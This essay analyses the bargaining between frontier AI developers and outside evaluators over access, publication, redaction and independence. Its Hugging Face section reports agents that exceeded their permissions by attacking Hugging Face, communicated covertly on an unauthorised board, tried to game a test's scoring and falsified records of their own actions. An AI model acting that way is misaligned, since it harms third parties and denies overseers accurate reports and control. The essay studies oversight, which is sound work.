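The least obvious thing outsiders give these employees is pressure on the company. An employee who wants to delay a release can tell her manager that METR will probably publish a harsh review if the company goes ahead. This helps her even if the company resents METR for it. An outsider who promises never to criticise the company therefore takes this help away from employees who agree with the criticism.

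Jobs, status and credits benefit the outsider, while a changed decision mostly benefits people who will never hear about the exchange. Outsiders can easily mistake their own gains for progress on safety. An evaluator with a bigger computing budget and regular invitations to the company's offices may feel that the relationship is going well even if no model is any safer.

### What a company can't make for itself

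Lobbyists also have to offer something to get a meeting. Bouwen (2002), in *A Comparative Study of Business Lobbying in the European Parliament*, asks why some business groups get more access than others to the institutions of the European Union. He treats lobbying as an exchange in which officials give access in return for information they need, which he calls *access goods*. An institution's critical resource is the access good it most needs to function, and he expects whoever can supply the best version of it most efficiently to get the most access.

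What an institution most needs from outsiders depends on its job. The European Commission drafts detailed laws with too few staff, so it needs technical knowledge, which large firms have. The European Parliament judges those drafts later and from a European point of view. It needs less technical detail and more information about what a whole industry wants, which a European trade association can provide.

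A frontier developer employs many of the world's best AI researchers, but it can't judge itself independently. Albareda, writing about access to the EU's executive, lists both information and legitimacy among the things that officials and interest groups seek from each other. Legitimacy is probably the most important thing METR supplies. That would explain why companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars open their records to a nonprofit that, according to CNBC, has fewer than 50 full-time staff. A little-known specialist has to offer something else, such as a tested method that saves a team a month of work.

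People in the company also want different things at different times. A researcher planning a training run may want technical advice, while the communications staff may want a favourable quote the week before launch. If a company ignores an evaluator for months and then asks for a quote, it probably wants to use the evaluator's name more than it wants advice.

Bouwen considers access necessary for influencing EU law but warns that it does not guarantee influence. Access may not be necessary for influencing AI companies, because a critic who has never met anyone at OpenAI can still change its decisions by persuading its customers or a state legislature.

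### Who has the stronger hand

Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gives a way to work out which side can demand more. He argues that power belongs to a relationship, so it makes no sense to call someone powerful without specifying over whom. One party's power over another equals the other's dependence on it:

*P(A over B) = D(B on A)*

B's dependence on A rises with how much B wants what A controls, and falls as B can get it more easily elsewhere. Emerson specifies only the direction of each effect because he thought the exact relationship had to be found by experiment. A's advantage is its power over B minus B's power over A.

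METR depends heavily on OpenAI for access to the unreleased OpenAI models it wants to study, which it can't get elsewhere. OpenAI wants credible outside checks, but several organisations can provide them, and no federal law requires OpenAI to get them. OpenAI therefore has more bargaining power in most negotiations. METR depends less on OpenAI for money. CNBC reports that METR announced commitments of around $71 million over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

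Emerson identified four ways in which an unequal relationship can become more equal, and each has a version for evaluators.

- The weaker party can want less. METR could do more of its research on models that anyone can use.
- It can find another source. Access at Anthropic is a partial substitute for access at OpenAI, and a law that guaranteed access would be a better one.
- The stronger party can come to want more from the weaker one. If customers start asking whether METR has tested a model, OpenAI will need METR more. Emerson thought the weaker party often achieves this by giving the stronger one status. For an evaluator that means praising the company, which uses up the credibility it is bargaining with.
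- The stronger party can lose its alternatives. If all the respected evaluators refused contracts that banned publication, OpenAI could not simply hire the next one on the list.

A law that requires audits does not automatically strengthen auditors, because they still compete to please companies if each company can choose its own auditor. Andrew Freedman, who runs the policy nonprofit Fathom, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators who rely on the big developers for revenue could "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom helped draft the part of the FRONTIER Act that would have the government license evaluators, so he is defending his own proposal, but the incentive he describes is real.

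Emerson also describes *cost reduction*, in which the weaker party changes its own values so that the other side's demands hurt less. An evaluator that decides publication never mattered much will feel better about a contract that forbids it, but it will depend on the company just as much as before, and the company can still demand something else.

Bargaining power can shift quickly. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI had a much greater need for someone credible to say what had happened. Outsiders are probably in their strongest position in the weeks after an incident, so an evaluator would benefit from deciding beforehand what to ask for.

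### Credibility now, commitments later

An outsider often gives something before the company does. A company gains credibility on the day it announces a partnership, but it may not have to deliver what it promised for months or years. OpenAI, for example, got credit for its Superalignment pledge years before all the computing power was due.

A company can have a selfish reason to keep such a promise if it wants the outsider's cooperation to continue. Suppose an evaluator's cooperation is worth *v* to the company in each period, where a period might be the time between two model releases. Let *d*, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight the company puts on the next period compared with this one. Next period's cooperation is then worth *dv* today, the one after that is worth *d²v*, and so on. The total is

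*S = dv + d²v + d³v + …*

Multiplying both sides by *d* gives the same series without its first term. Subtracting that from *S* leaves *S − dS = dv*, so

*S = dv / (1 − d)*

If the company breaks its promise and the evaluator leaves for good, the company loses *S*. So a selfish company will keep the promise only if its one-off gain from breaking it is at most *dv/(1 − d)*.

With *v* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, the limit is 0.8/0.2, or 4, so the company will keep its word unless breaking it would gain more than four periods' worth of cooperation. With *d* = 0.5, the limit falls to 1. Delaying a launch can cost a lot, so a company that puts this little weight on the future will often gain by breaking a promise to delay.

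*d* might be low because of impatience, or because the relationship may end for an unrelated reason, such as a reorganisation. If a company values the next period at 95% of this one and there is an 84% chance of the relationship lasting until then, *d* is about 0.8. If that chance is 53%, *d* is about 0.5. OpenAI has replaced or reassigned its senior safety staff so often that outsiders dealing with it should assume a fairly low *d*.

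As Emerson's point about alternatives implies, only the part of the cooperation that the company can't get elsewhere counts towards *v*. If a rival evaluator would provide 70% of the benefit, *v* falls from 1 to 0.3, and at *d* = 0.8 the limit falls from 4 to 1.2.

The outsider also has to notice the broken promise. If there is only a 25% chance of that, the company's expected loss is a quarter of *S*, so the limit of 4 becomes 1. The Superalignment pledge had this weakness because it was vague. And the company has to believe that the outsider would leave. An evaluator with nowhere else to go may complain and stay, so the company loses little by breaking its promise.

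Outsiders can improve their position by dividing the exchange into stages. If the limit is 4, a promise that the company could gain 6 by breaking is unsafe, but three promises that it could gain 2 by breaking might each be safe if the evaluator decides after each one whether to continue. An evaluator can also wait until it has the promised access before praising the company for granting it.

The model treats a company as a single self-interested decision-maker, so it underestimates some executives, who keep promises because they made them. It also overestimates how reliable the company is, since the person who made a promise may want to keep it but lose the argument to a colleague who never met the evaluator.

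Companies face the same problem when they show an outsider unpublished data, because the outsider can't forget it. That is one reason they ask for confidentiality agreements first.

### Open Philanthropy's board seat

In March 2017 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy announced a grant of $10 million a year for three years to OpenAI, then a nonprofit less than two years old. In return, Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board and, with one other member, was to oversee its work on safety and governance.

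Open Philanthropy funded OpenAI mostly to build a relationship with it. Its *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains that OpenAI first asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded by proposing a partnership. Open Philanthropy thought the grant would probably do some good by itself, but said the case for it "hinges on" the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety and governance.

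It said it chose OpenAI partly because it saw OpenAI and DeepMind as the two leading organisations openly working towards transformative AI. It thought that if such AI arrived within 20 years, OpenAI would be fairly likely to have far more influence over events than any group working only on reducing risk. It also wanted to learn about the field and meet its best researchers, and it hoped that close involvement would make safety research more respectable, inside OpenAI and elsewhere. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research and for analysis of future policy problems.

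By Emerson's reasoning, the grant gave Open Philanthropy little power over OpenAI. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the grant's size partly because OpenAI had significant income from other sources. That income was a good reason not to worry that OpenAI would collapse without the grant, but it also made OpenAI less dependent on Open Philanthropy. According to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a discussion on the effective altruism forum, Altman offered the seat more as a friendly invitation that Open Philanthropy was free to decline than as a way to close a deal.

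Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, argued that if the money didn't matter much to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else, which he thought was validation. Open Philanthropy, a funder known for its concern about AI risk, was publicly supporting OpenAI with a grant that by his count was larger than all of the funder's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman called the validation mutual, and Open Philanthropy's hope of making safety work more respectable supports this. But OpenAI benefited immediately, while Open Philanthropy had to wait to see what the board seat would achieve.

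Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had concretely changed what OpenAI did. This was the right question, but nobody has clearly answered it in public. In an announcement a little over two years after its founding, OpenAI listed Karnofsky on its board alongside Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and Sam Altman. It also said it was broadening its funding base to pay for more staff and computing power, which would have made it less dependent on any one funder. A commenter in the forum discussion said that Karnofsky had been "holding space for safety and governance concerns" and encouraging the other leaders to spend time on them, but that influence on a board is hard to demonstrate. The commenter also disagreed that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant.

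The published evidence doesn't identify any decision that the seat changed, though it may have prevented bad ones that nobody outside heard about. For $30 million and several years of a senior person's attention, the seat should have produced at least one identifiable result. After Karnofsky had left, the board's failed attempt to remove Altman showed that even a majority of the board had less power than it seemed.

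Open Philanthropy disclosed in 2017 that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, advised it on technical matters and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. OpenAI staff also reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before publication. A reader in 2017 therefore could not have treated the grant as an independent judgement that OpenAI was safe, though none of this shows that the grant was a mistake. The personal relationships outlasted the arrangement, and Amodei now runs Anthropic, where Karnofsky works.

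### The Hugging Face investigation

Nine years later, OpenAI gave outsiders information instead of a seat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report their findings on the July attack on Hugging Face in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work at METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research. Greenblatt was contracting with METR, according to METR's copy of the report, so this was closer to one outside team than to two organisations checking each other.

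METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the company let it use the GPT-5.6 Sol model for free to analyse the data. The investigators estimate that this came to about $400,000 in credits. They spent the credits on the investigation and could not have used them to pay salaries.

The team agreed the terms with OpenAI on 29 July and published on 26 August. OpenAI first planned for two days at its offices, then invited the team back twice to fill gaps in the data, which made it six days. By the end, the team had about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents had set up without permission. They also spoke with nine researchers in some depth. They could not question the main model involved, and OpenAI said that its own researchers couldn't either.

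The return visits got the team a fuller set of transcripts. At first it had only about 285, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. OpenAI later supplied nearly 1,200, selected by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators then tested how complete the collection was, which outsiders can rarely do so directly. They took 100 random messages and looked for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board.

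Their main findings were these:

- About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.
- The agents seemed to want mainly to learn how the cybersecurity test scored them, so that they could cheat on it. They were less interested in stealing the answers.
- They recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group.
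- Around 7% of the transcripts contained places where an agent had falsified the record of its own actions. All the cases the team noticed were small tests.

The three investigators had far too much material to read themselves, so these findings rely on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol agents. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. The investigators caught errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. They also thought it tended to describe the attacking agents too charitably.

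OpenAI got a good deal. It used the team's work in its own report, and the investigators wrote that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent". It also ruled out questions about its safeguards, its own inquiry and its planned repairs. One researcher mentioned that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they obeyed one another, but the team could not pursue this. At OpenAI's request, the team examined whether the test itself had contributed, and found that it had, because many of its tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. That finding seems correct, but it is also less damaging to OpenAI than a fault in how it trains its models would be.

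The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had also asked for independent researchers to trace such behaviour to particular training runs and judge whether a company's fixes would work. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months, and that a narrower investigation, roughly the kind it got, could establish the basic facts sooner.

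A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, accused OpenAI of "demanding these extremely restrictive terms" and then taking full credit for an independent investigation. The commenter did not blame the investigators, and wanted them to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates plane crashes, has. The criticism is fair about the investigation's scope and OpenAI's right to remove non-public information from the report. But the investigators stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it, and they published plenty that embarrassed the company. One investigator's personal post on Planned Obsolescence, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the attack a major warning shot and possibly the last one.

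This exchange was better for the outsiders than the 2017 grant. OpenAI handed over the data before it received any credit, and the public got the findings on the same day OpenAI got the credibility. No important part of the exchange depended on a promise about later years, but its weakness is that OpenAI can refuse next time.

### If every outsider took a job inside

Independent checking can also help prevent a company from releasing a catastrophically dangerous model that its staff sincerely believe is safe. That belief could arise because optimists joined early and were promoted, while pessimists left. The people who remain share colleagues, secrets and a financial interest in the company, and may have to decide quickly. An outsider who will publicly point out the flaws in a weak safety argument gives insiders a reason to write a better one from the start.

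A calculation with invented figures shows why independence matters. Suppose a company's own reviewers and outside reviewers each miss a serious flaw 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both groups will miss the flaw only 9% of the time. If they share all their assumptions, both will miss it 30% of the time, and the outside review adds nothing.

Many individuals still have strong reasons to join a company. An employee knows which safeguards are in use, can see unpublished results and may have permission to change things. At a company that takes the risks seriously, a researcher could easily get several times as much done as she would outside, and her departure would weaken the outside check only slightly. But every other outsider can reason the same way, and if they all join, the check disappears without anyone intending it.

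Other things would disappear with it. Outsiders can tell a legislator what they think without risking their jobs or shares. They can give the same research to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, while a company may keep its employees' work to itself. Governments may also need people to verify companies' claims, and might not trust current or recent employees to do it. This group of outsiders would be hard to rebuild quickly, because its members would have signed confidentiality agreements and acquired shares.

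Working outside an AI company doesn't guarantee an independent view. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes a field where researchers can get training and funding and publish their own work without leaving its "ideological island". Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the Alignment Research Center, told Transformer that people who expect AGI within two years may feel they have no time to write. That is understandable, but it means fewer people from other fields examine their work. If METR's staff and Anthropic's staff learned about AI risk from the same people, their mistakes may be closer to the 30% case than the 9% one. Adding a crash investigator or a bank auditor to an evaluation team might then catch more errors than adding another AI safety researcher.

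## Setting the terms of access

After a company invites an evaluator, the two still have to agree on what the evaluator's staff may see, whom they may talk to and what they may publish. In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI agreed that they should have "editorial independence". But in October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies were seeking significant control over what embedded evaluators could publish.

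The companies were worried about trade secrets. Two ideas under discussion were to have company employees watch the embedded teams work and to bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at a rival at the same time. As of 5 October, both companies still wanted strict editorial control, according to the two sources. One person familiar with the matter said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have progressed.

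Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before would control their methods, conclusions and publications, but that it kept the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI denied wanting to approve the full text of reports. It said it normally redacts confidential information and lets evaluators disclose whether it made major redactions.

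Evaluators had already published their minimum conditions in a September letter signed by more than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. They asked for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On 14 October METR proposed that developers also allow private staff interviews and timely publication, and be open about redactions and limits on access. Neither company had to accept any of this, and their concessions vary a lot between contracts.

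### The contracts of autumn 2026

Anthropic has three levels of access for evaluators, according to Reuters. Evaluators at the lowest level investigate narrow questions and need the company's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they may challenge publicly. Only METR has the top level, which adds employee-like access. SecureBio is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Clubic reports that Anthropic restricts newer partners until it knows they can keep secrets and have the skills and resources for the work.

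The table lists the main terms as the companies and evaluators have described them. Its sources include Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) and the November announcements that Mowshowitz quotes.

| Arrangement | Subject | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR (15 October) | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six METR staff see roughly what Anthropic's risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Anthropic has no veto but can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand |
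| Anthropic with Accenture's Faculty (18 September) | Model tests, alignment assessments and safeguards | More limited than METR's so far | Anthropic reserves the right to approve reports by new evaluators |
| OpenAI with Apollo Research (16 November) | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, data and staff | Two reports; OpenAI can ask for redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
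| OpenAI with METR (16 November) | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; probably a further test of its monitoring | Versions of the model from that run, and its training, test and monitoring records | After OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| OpenAI with Transluce (16 November) | OpenAI's tests for deception and manipulation | Models, safety documents and researchers that OpenAI approves in advance | After redaction; Transluce will also report refused requests for access |
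| OpenAI with Goodfire (16 November) | The internal workings of models during training | "Deep access" to models and systems | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers; Goodfire will publish some findings |

Faculty's position has changed since the first announcement. In September, Anthropic said embedded evaluators had access comparable to an employee's, but added that many details were unsettled. A month later, it said that all its partnerships except the one with METR were at an early stage and came with fewer rights. Anyone who read only the September announcement would think Faculty had more freedom than it does.

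### Scope

A strong scope clause names a claim that could be false, lists the evidence needed to test it, and lets the evaluator follow up on its findings. Under a weak clause, the company chooses both the question and the evidence.

Apollo's agreement does well on the first point. It will assess four claims: that training gave models no incentive for subversion, that demanding tests do not elicit it, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Any of these could be false, and OpenAI would not want Apollo to find that. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risks or intellectual property. Almost anything about how a company trains its models could count as intellectual property. Apollo can at least list the questions it could not assess.

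METR will set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within one training run. Choosing the largest run was good because it makes it hard to argue that OpenAI picked an easy target. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. METR's ideal was access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying similar questions. With less access, METR might show that a model deceives its users but be unable to tell which part of the training caused it.

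The main technical gap in evaluators' access at Anthropic is model architecture, the design of the model. Anthropic fears leaks because evaluators may also work for other companies, though it says it generally tries to share such details when the stakes justify it. The exclusion could matter because a new design might, for example, let a model do more of its reasoning in a form that people can't read, and METR would want to know that early.

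A broad scope is also of little use without enough people to cover it. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents and to miss whatever they don't reach. He is right that six people can't check everything, but they can check a few important claims well if they choose the claims themselves and tell readers what they left out.

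### Approved staff and attestation

Employees can tell an evaluator which records to ask for and which official explanations their colleagues don't believe. A weak clause on access to staff lets the evaluator meet only people the company has picked, perhaps with a manager in the room. A strong one allows any employee to approach the evaluator privately, without the company learning who did.

OpenAI's arrangement with Apollo is closer to the weak version. It combines a list of approved staff with *attestation*, a formal company statement confirming something that an evaluator learned from an employee. The two rules work like this:

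1. OpenAI selects the employees whom Apollo may talk to.
2. If anyone else contacts Apollo, Apollo has to tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with them. Apollo can also ask to talk to people who are not on the list.
3. When Apollo learns something from an employee, it looks for independent evidence. If it finds enough, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction.
4. If it can't find enough, it asks OpenAI for an attestation.
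5. If OpenAI provides one, Apollo can publish the information. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, but can't publish what the employee told it.

In an invented example, an engineer on the list tells Apollo that her team turned off the monitoring of some internal agents for two weeks because it slowed them down. This bears directly on the claim that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, since nobody would have noticed an attempt in those weeks. Apollo asks for the monitoring records, which OpenAI withholds for security reasons, and then for an attestation, which OpenAI declines to give. Apollo can then write that OpenAI refused to attest to something relevant to internal use and that this lowers Apollo's confidence, but not that the monitoring was off for two weeks. Readers therefore can't tell whether the refusal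 concerned a gap in monitoring or just a disagreement about wording.

There are decent reasons for requiring confirmation. An engineer may be mistaken or repeating a rumour, and a signed company statement is stronger evidence than a remark over lunch. OpenAI would also take a legal risk by attesting to something false while California is suing it. But the rule gives the final say to the party with the most to lose from the finding. Under a fairer rule, OpenAI would have ten working days to correct the claim, and Apollo could then publish it with OpenAI's response and a warning that Apollo could not confirm it.

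Asking for an attestation can also expose the source. If only three people on the approved list knew about the monitoring, OpenAI can infer from the request that one of them probably talked.

Internal messages would help with both problems, because they record what people said before they knew an evaluator would ask. They also let an evaluator find things that nobody thought to mention. A weak clause excludes internal messages or lets the company choose extracts. A strong one lets the evaluator search the channels that the company's own risk staff can read, except for personnel matters, customer data and legal advice. METR's access at Anthropic is roughly equal to that of the risk assessment teams, so it presumably includes many of their messages. OpenAI's assessors have no such access, and Von Arx of Nightingale objected to this. However, employees who know that outsiders may read a channel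 could move their franker conversations elsewhere.

### Altman's promise of employee-like access

Altman promised in September that evaluators would have "employee-like access". An ordinary employee can message a colleague without asking permission, read other teams' discussions, and discover a problem by accident, but OpenAI's assessors can do little of this.

Von Arx told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. She considers these conversations important because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. Tomek Korbak, one of the three employees OpenAI dismissed in October, had been the technical contact for the outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack. He called Altman's September post "just an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mowshowitz noticed that OpenAI linked the new programme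 to its commitments under the White House accord but did not mention Altman's pledge. He hopes the pilot will be a step towards keeping that pledge.

OpenAI answered that assessors can ask to talk to staff who are not on the list and can request official statements about what they learn informally. It expects to deepen the relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, wrote that the company was giving "deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models our researchers use".

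Her claim is fair. ITPro reports that, depending on the assessment, OpenAI will share source code, training data, unfinished versions of models and monitoring systems. Few outsiders have seen such things at a frontier developer. But this access is for a set task, which is much less than Altman promised. Anthropic has comparable secrets and still let six outsiders talk to its staff much as colleagues would, so the restrictions were avoidable. OpenAI could reply that admitting four organisations creates more chances of a leak than admitting one. That might justify starting slowly, but OpenAI should then publish a date for the next increase in access.

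### Publication and redaction

A weak publication clause gives the company approval over the text. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. That restriction becomes a veto over publication if the company decides that everything the evaluator learned on site is confidential.

A strong clause lets the company remove only information in categories that both sides defined before the work began. The company then can't declare an embarrassing paragraph a trade secret after reading it. The clause should also set a deadline for the company's review, because a report is of little use once the developer has replaced the model it covers. METR has most of these terms at Anthropic. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that METR can also publicly describe the redactions and say whether it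 thinks they were justified, as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information.

Anthropic's August risk report shows what this kind of access can achieve. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of ...". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely to be too high than too low, though it considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

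The numerical difference is trivial, but "not yet" sounds more reassuring than "roughly two". Only someone with access to the private report could have pointed this out. Readers still can't check METR's calculation, because Anthropic treats many of the inputs as sensitive. They have to trust METR, which is why its right to complain about redactions matters so much.

Evaluators should also tell readers how much the redactions affected their conclusions. METR did this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It stated that, apart from redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. If evaluators make such a statement whenever it is true, readers will know to worry when one is missing.

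The terms of an access agreement can't remove informal pressure on outside reviewers. METR and Redwood edited the emphasis and tone of their Hugging Face report after feedback from OpenAI. They also said that when drafting and redacting it, they considered the risk of deterring companies from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. This pressure has not prevented all harsh verdicts. For example, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* rejected the argument in Anthropic's February risk report.

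### Payment, conflicts and later jobs

The worst payment clause lets the company hold back part of the fee until it is satisfied with the report. A fixed fee is better, but the company can still choose not to hire the evaluator again. The strongest option is to pay the evaluator from a fund the company does not control.

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for now but wants government or pooled funding in the long run, according to ANI's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*. METR was to use its own resources. It takes no payment for assessing risks, though companies give it free access to models and tokens, the units they use to measure a model's use (METR's *Featured Research*).

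Faculty's fee may be less of a problem than its parent company Accenture's other business with Anthropic. Accenture had revenue of about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so it could easily afford to lose an evaluation contract. But it has a joint business group with Anthropic, and a report that Claude is unsafe could hurt both companies' sales. Anthropic's own standard is that evaluators should not hold its shares or depend on it financially or operationally. Faculty may formally meet this standard, but its reports need more checking than METR's for as long as the joint group exists.

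Some critics, including David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, doubt METR's independence because, they argue, it has ties to Anthropic through the AI safety movement. METR can't fix this by refusing money. A strong conflict clause requires evaluators to publish shareholdings, other business and close relationships, and to take the affected people off the assessment, rather than just asking evaluators to avoid conflicts and letting them decide what counts as one.

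Confidentiality rules have a different purpose, which is to limit leaks. METR (2026), for example, sorts information into six levels, from public to restricted within the organisation. The October proposal to stop evaluators from working at two companies at once would also mainly protect secrets. It may be acceptable for individual staff, but if it applied to a whole organisation, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Being able to work with both gives METR some bargaining power with each, which it would then lose.

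A cooling-off period limits how soon people can move between the evaluator and the company. An assessor who hopes to work at OpenAI next year has a reason to be lenient with it now. One model is the US Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002, which bars an accounting firm from auditing a company if one of the company's top executives worked on its audit for the firm in the previous year.

A weak conflict-of-interest rule for an AI evaluator would ask staff to disclose a new job once they have accepted it. A strong rule would require them to disclose job talks with a company as soon as the talks begin, and to stop work on that company immediately. It would also keep anyone who left the company in the past year off its assessment. Under California law, most agreements that stop people from changing jobs are unenforceable, so an evaluator there probably can't forbid its staff to join Anthropic. It can instead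 promise to have someone else check the recent work of anyone who does.

### Disputes

Evaluators and companies will disagree about what counts as confidential or relevant. If the contract doesn't include a way to settle these disputes, the company wins by default, because it controls the building and the data. Transluce has negotiated the right to take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which has some independence from the managers who refused the request. But the committee's members also help govern OpenAI, so they are not neutral.

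A stronger clause would send disputes to someone neither side employs, who would have perhaps two weeks to decide. If the deadline passed without a decision, the evaluator could publish a description of the disagreement. The contract should also say that if the company ends the arrangement early, the evaluator may at least publish what it has already found and disclose that the company cut the work short. This would not stop a company from retaliating, but readers would find out about it.

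### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on auditors' incentives comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which requires highly polluting plants to have yearly environmental audits. Each plant used to choose and pay its own auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different system over two years, randomly assigning about half of 473 plants to new rules.

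For those plants, the experiment changed the auditors' incentives in four ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could not shop around for a lenient one.
- A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, set in advance.
- Other technical staff visited a random sample of the plants soon afterwards and repeated the measurements. These visits are called back-checks.
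- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in smoke), when the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of readings fell just below the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported that a plant complied in about 29% of cases, and the new rules cut this by about 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the rules changed auditors' behaviour, rather than replacing bad auditors with good ones.

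The plants then cut their emissions by a modest 0.21 standard deviations on average, compared with plants under the old rules. A standard deviation measures how much emissions typically vary between plants. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants.

A simple inequality shows why the changes worked. An auditor who cares only about money will lie if

*b > c × L*

where *b* is the profit from keeping the client happy, *c* is the chance of getting caught, and *L* is the loss if caught. Suppose, with invented figures, that *b* is 100, *c* is 1% and *L* is 1,000. Lying gains 100 and costs 10 on average, so the auditor lies. Random assignment and central payment reduce *b* to nearly zero, because a happy client can't reward the auditor. If back-checks raise *c* to 20%, lying also costs 200 on average, and the auditor tells the truth. The researchers introduced most of these changes together,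 so the results can't show exactly how much each one contributed.

The contracts of 2026 have almost none of these features.

| Arrangement | Random assignment | Payment the company doesn't control | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | No | Yes, apart from free use of models | No |
| Anthropic with Faculty | No | No, Anthropic pays directly | No |
| OpenAI with METR | No | Yes, apart from free use of models | No |
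| OpenAI with Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire | No | No central fund exists | No, though Apollo's and METR's subjects overlap |

METR comes closest, but taking no fee does not reduce *b* to zero. METR wants access from Anthropic and OpenAI, and they can refuse it next time. Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the public benefit corporation Humane Intelligence, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost". A central fund would solve Faculty's problem, but METR needs a right of access that the company can't withdraw, which probably requires a law.

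Gujarat also had two advantages that AI evaluation lacks. Anyone with the right equipment can measure smoke again the next day, while two honest teams may disagree about whether a model is inclined to deceive people. And plants had a reason to clean up because the regulator could punish them, whereas an AI company may face only bad publicity after a bad report.

Some of the method would still transfer. Evaluators could have a second team recheck the more factual parts of an assessment, such as whether monitoring was switched on or how many incidents a log contains. There are too few qualified organisations to assign them at random, but an evaluator can insist on choosing training runs or transcripts at random instead of accepting the company's selection. OpenAI and Anthropic could agree to both measures now, without a new law.

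### Accepting, renegotiating or refusing an offer

Before signing a contract, an evaluator can draft the most embarrassing paragraph it might plausibly need to publish about the company, such as one reporting that monitoring was off for two weeks, and ask the company's lawyers whether the contract would allow its publication. Their answer will be more useful than a general assurance of independence.

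The evaluator should refuse if any of these is true and the company won't change it:

- The company can block a finding because it is unfavourable, or can call anything it likes confidential.
- The evaluator may not tell readers that the company withheld evidence or cut text.
- Payment depends on what the report concludes.
- The company can announce the partnership but the evaluator can't correct a misleading description of it.

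It should renegotiate if:

- The company chooses which staff the evaluator meets, or learns who approached it.
- The evaluator can't publish what employees say without the company's confirmation. A deadline for the company to respond is a reasonable substitute.
- The team is too small or the time too short for the question. If the company won't give more time, the evaluator should ask a smaller question.
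- The company has no deadline for reviewing drafts, or settles all disputes itself.
- The evaluator's parent company sells the developer's products, or its staff are free to negotiate jobs with the developer while assessing it.

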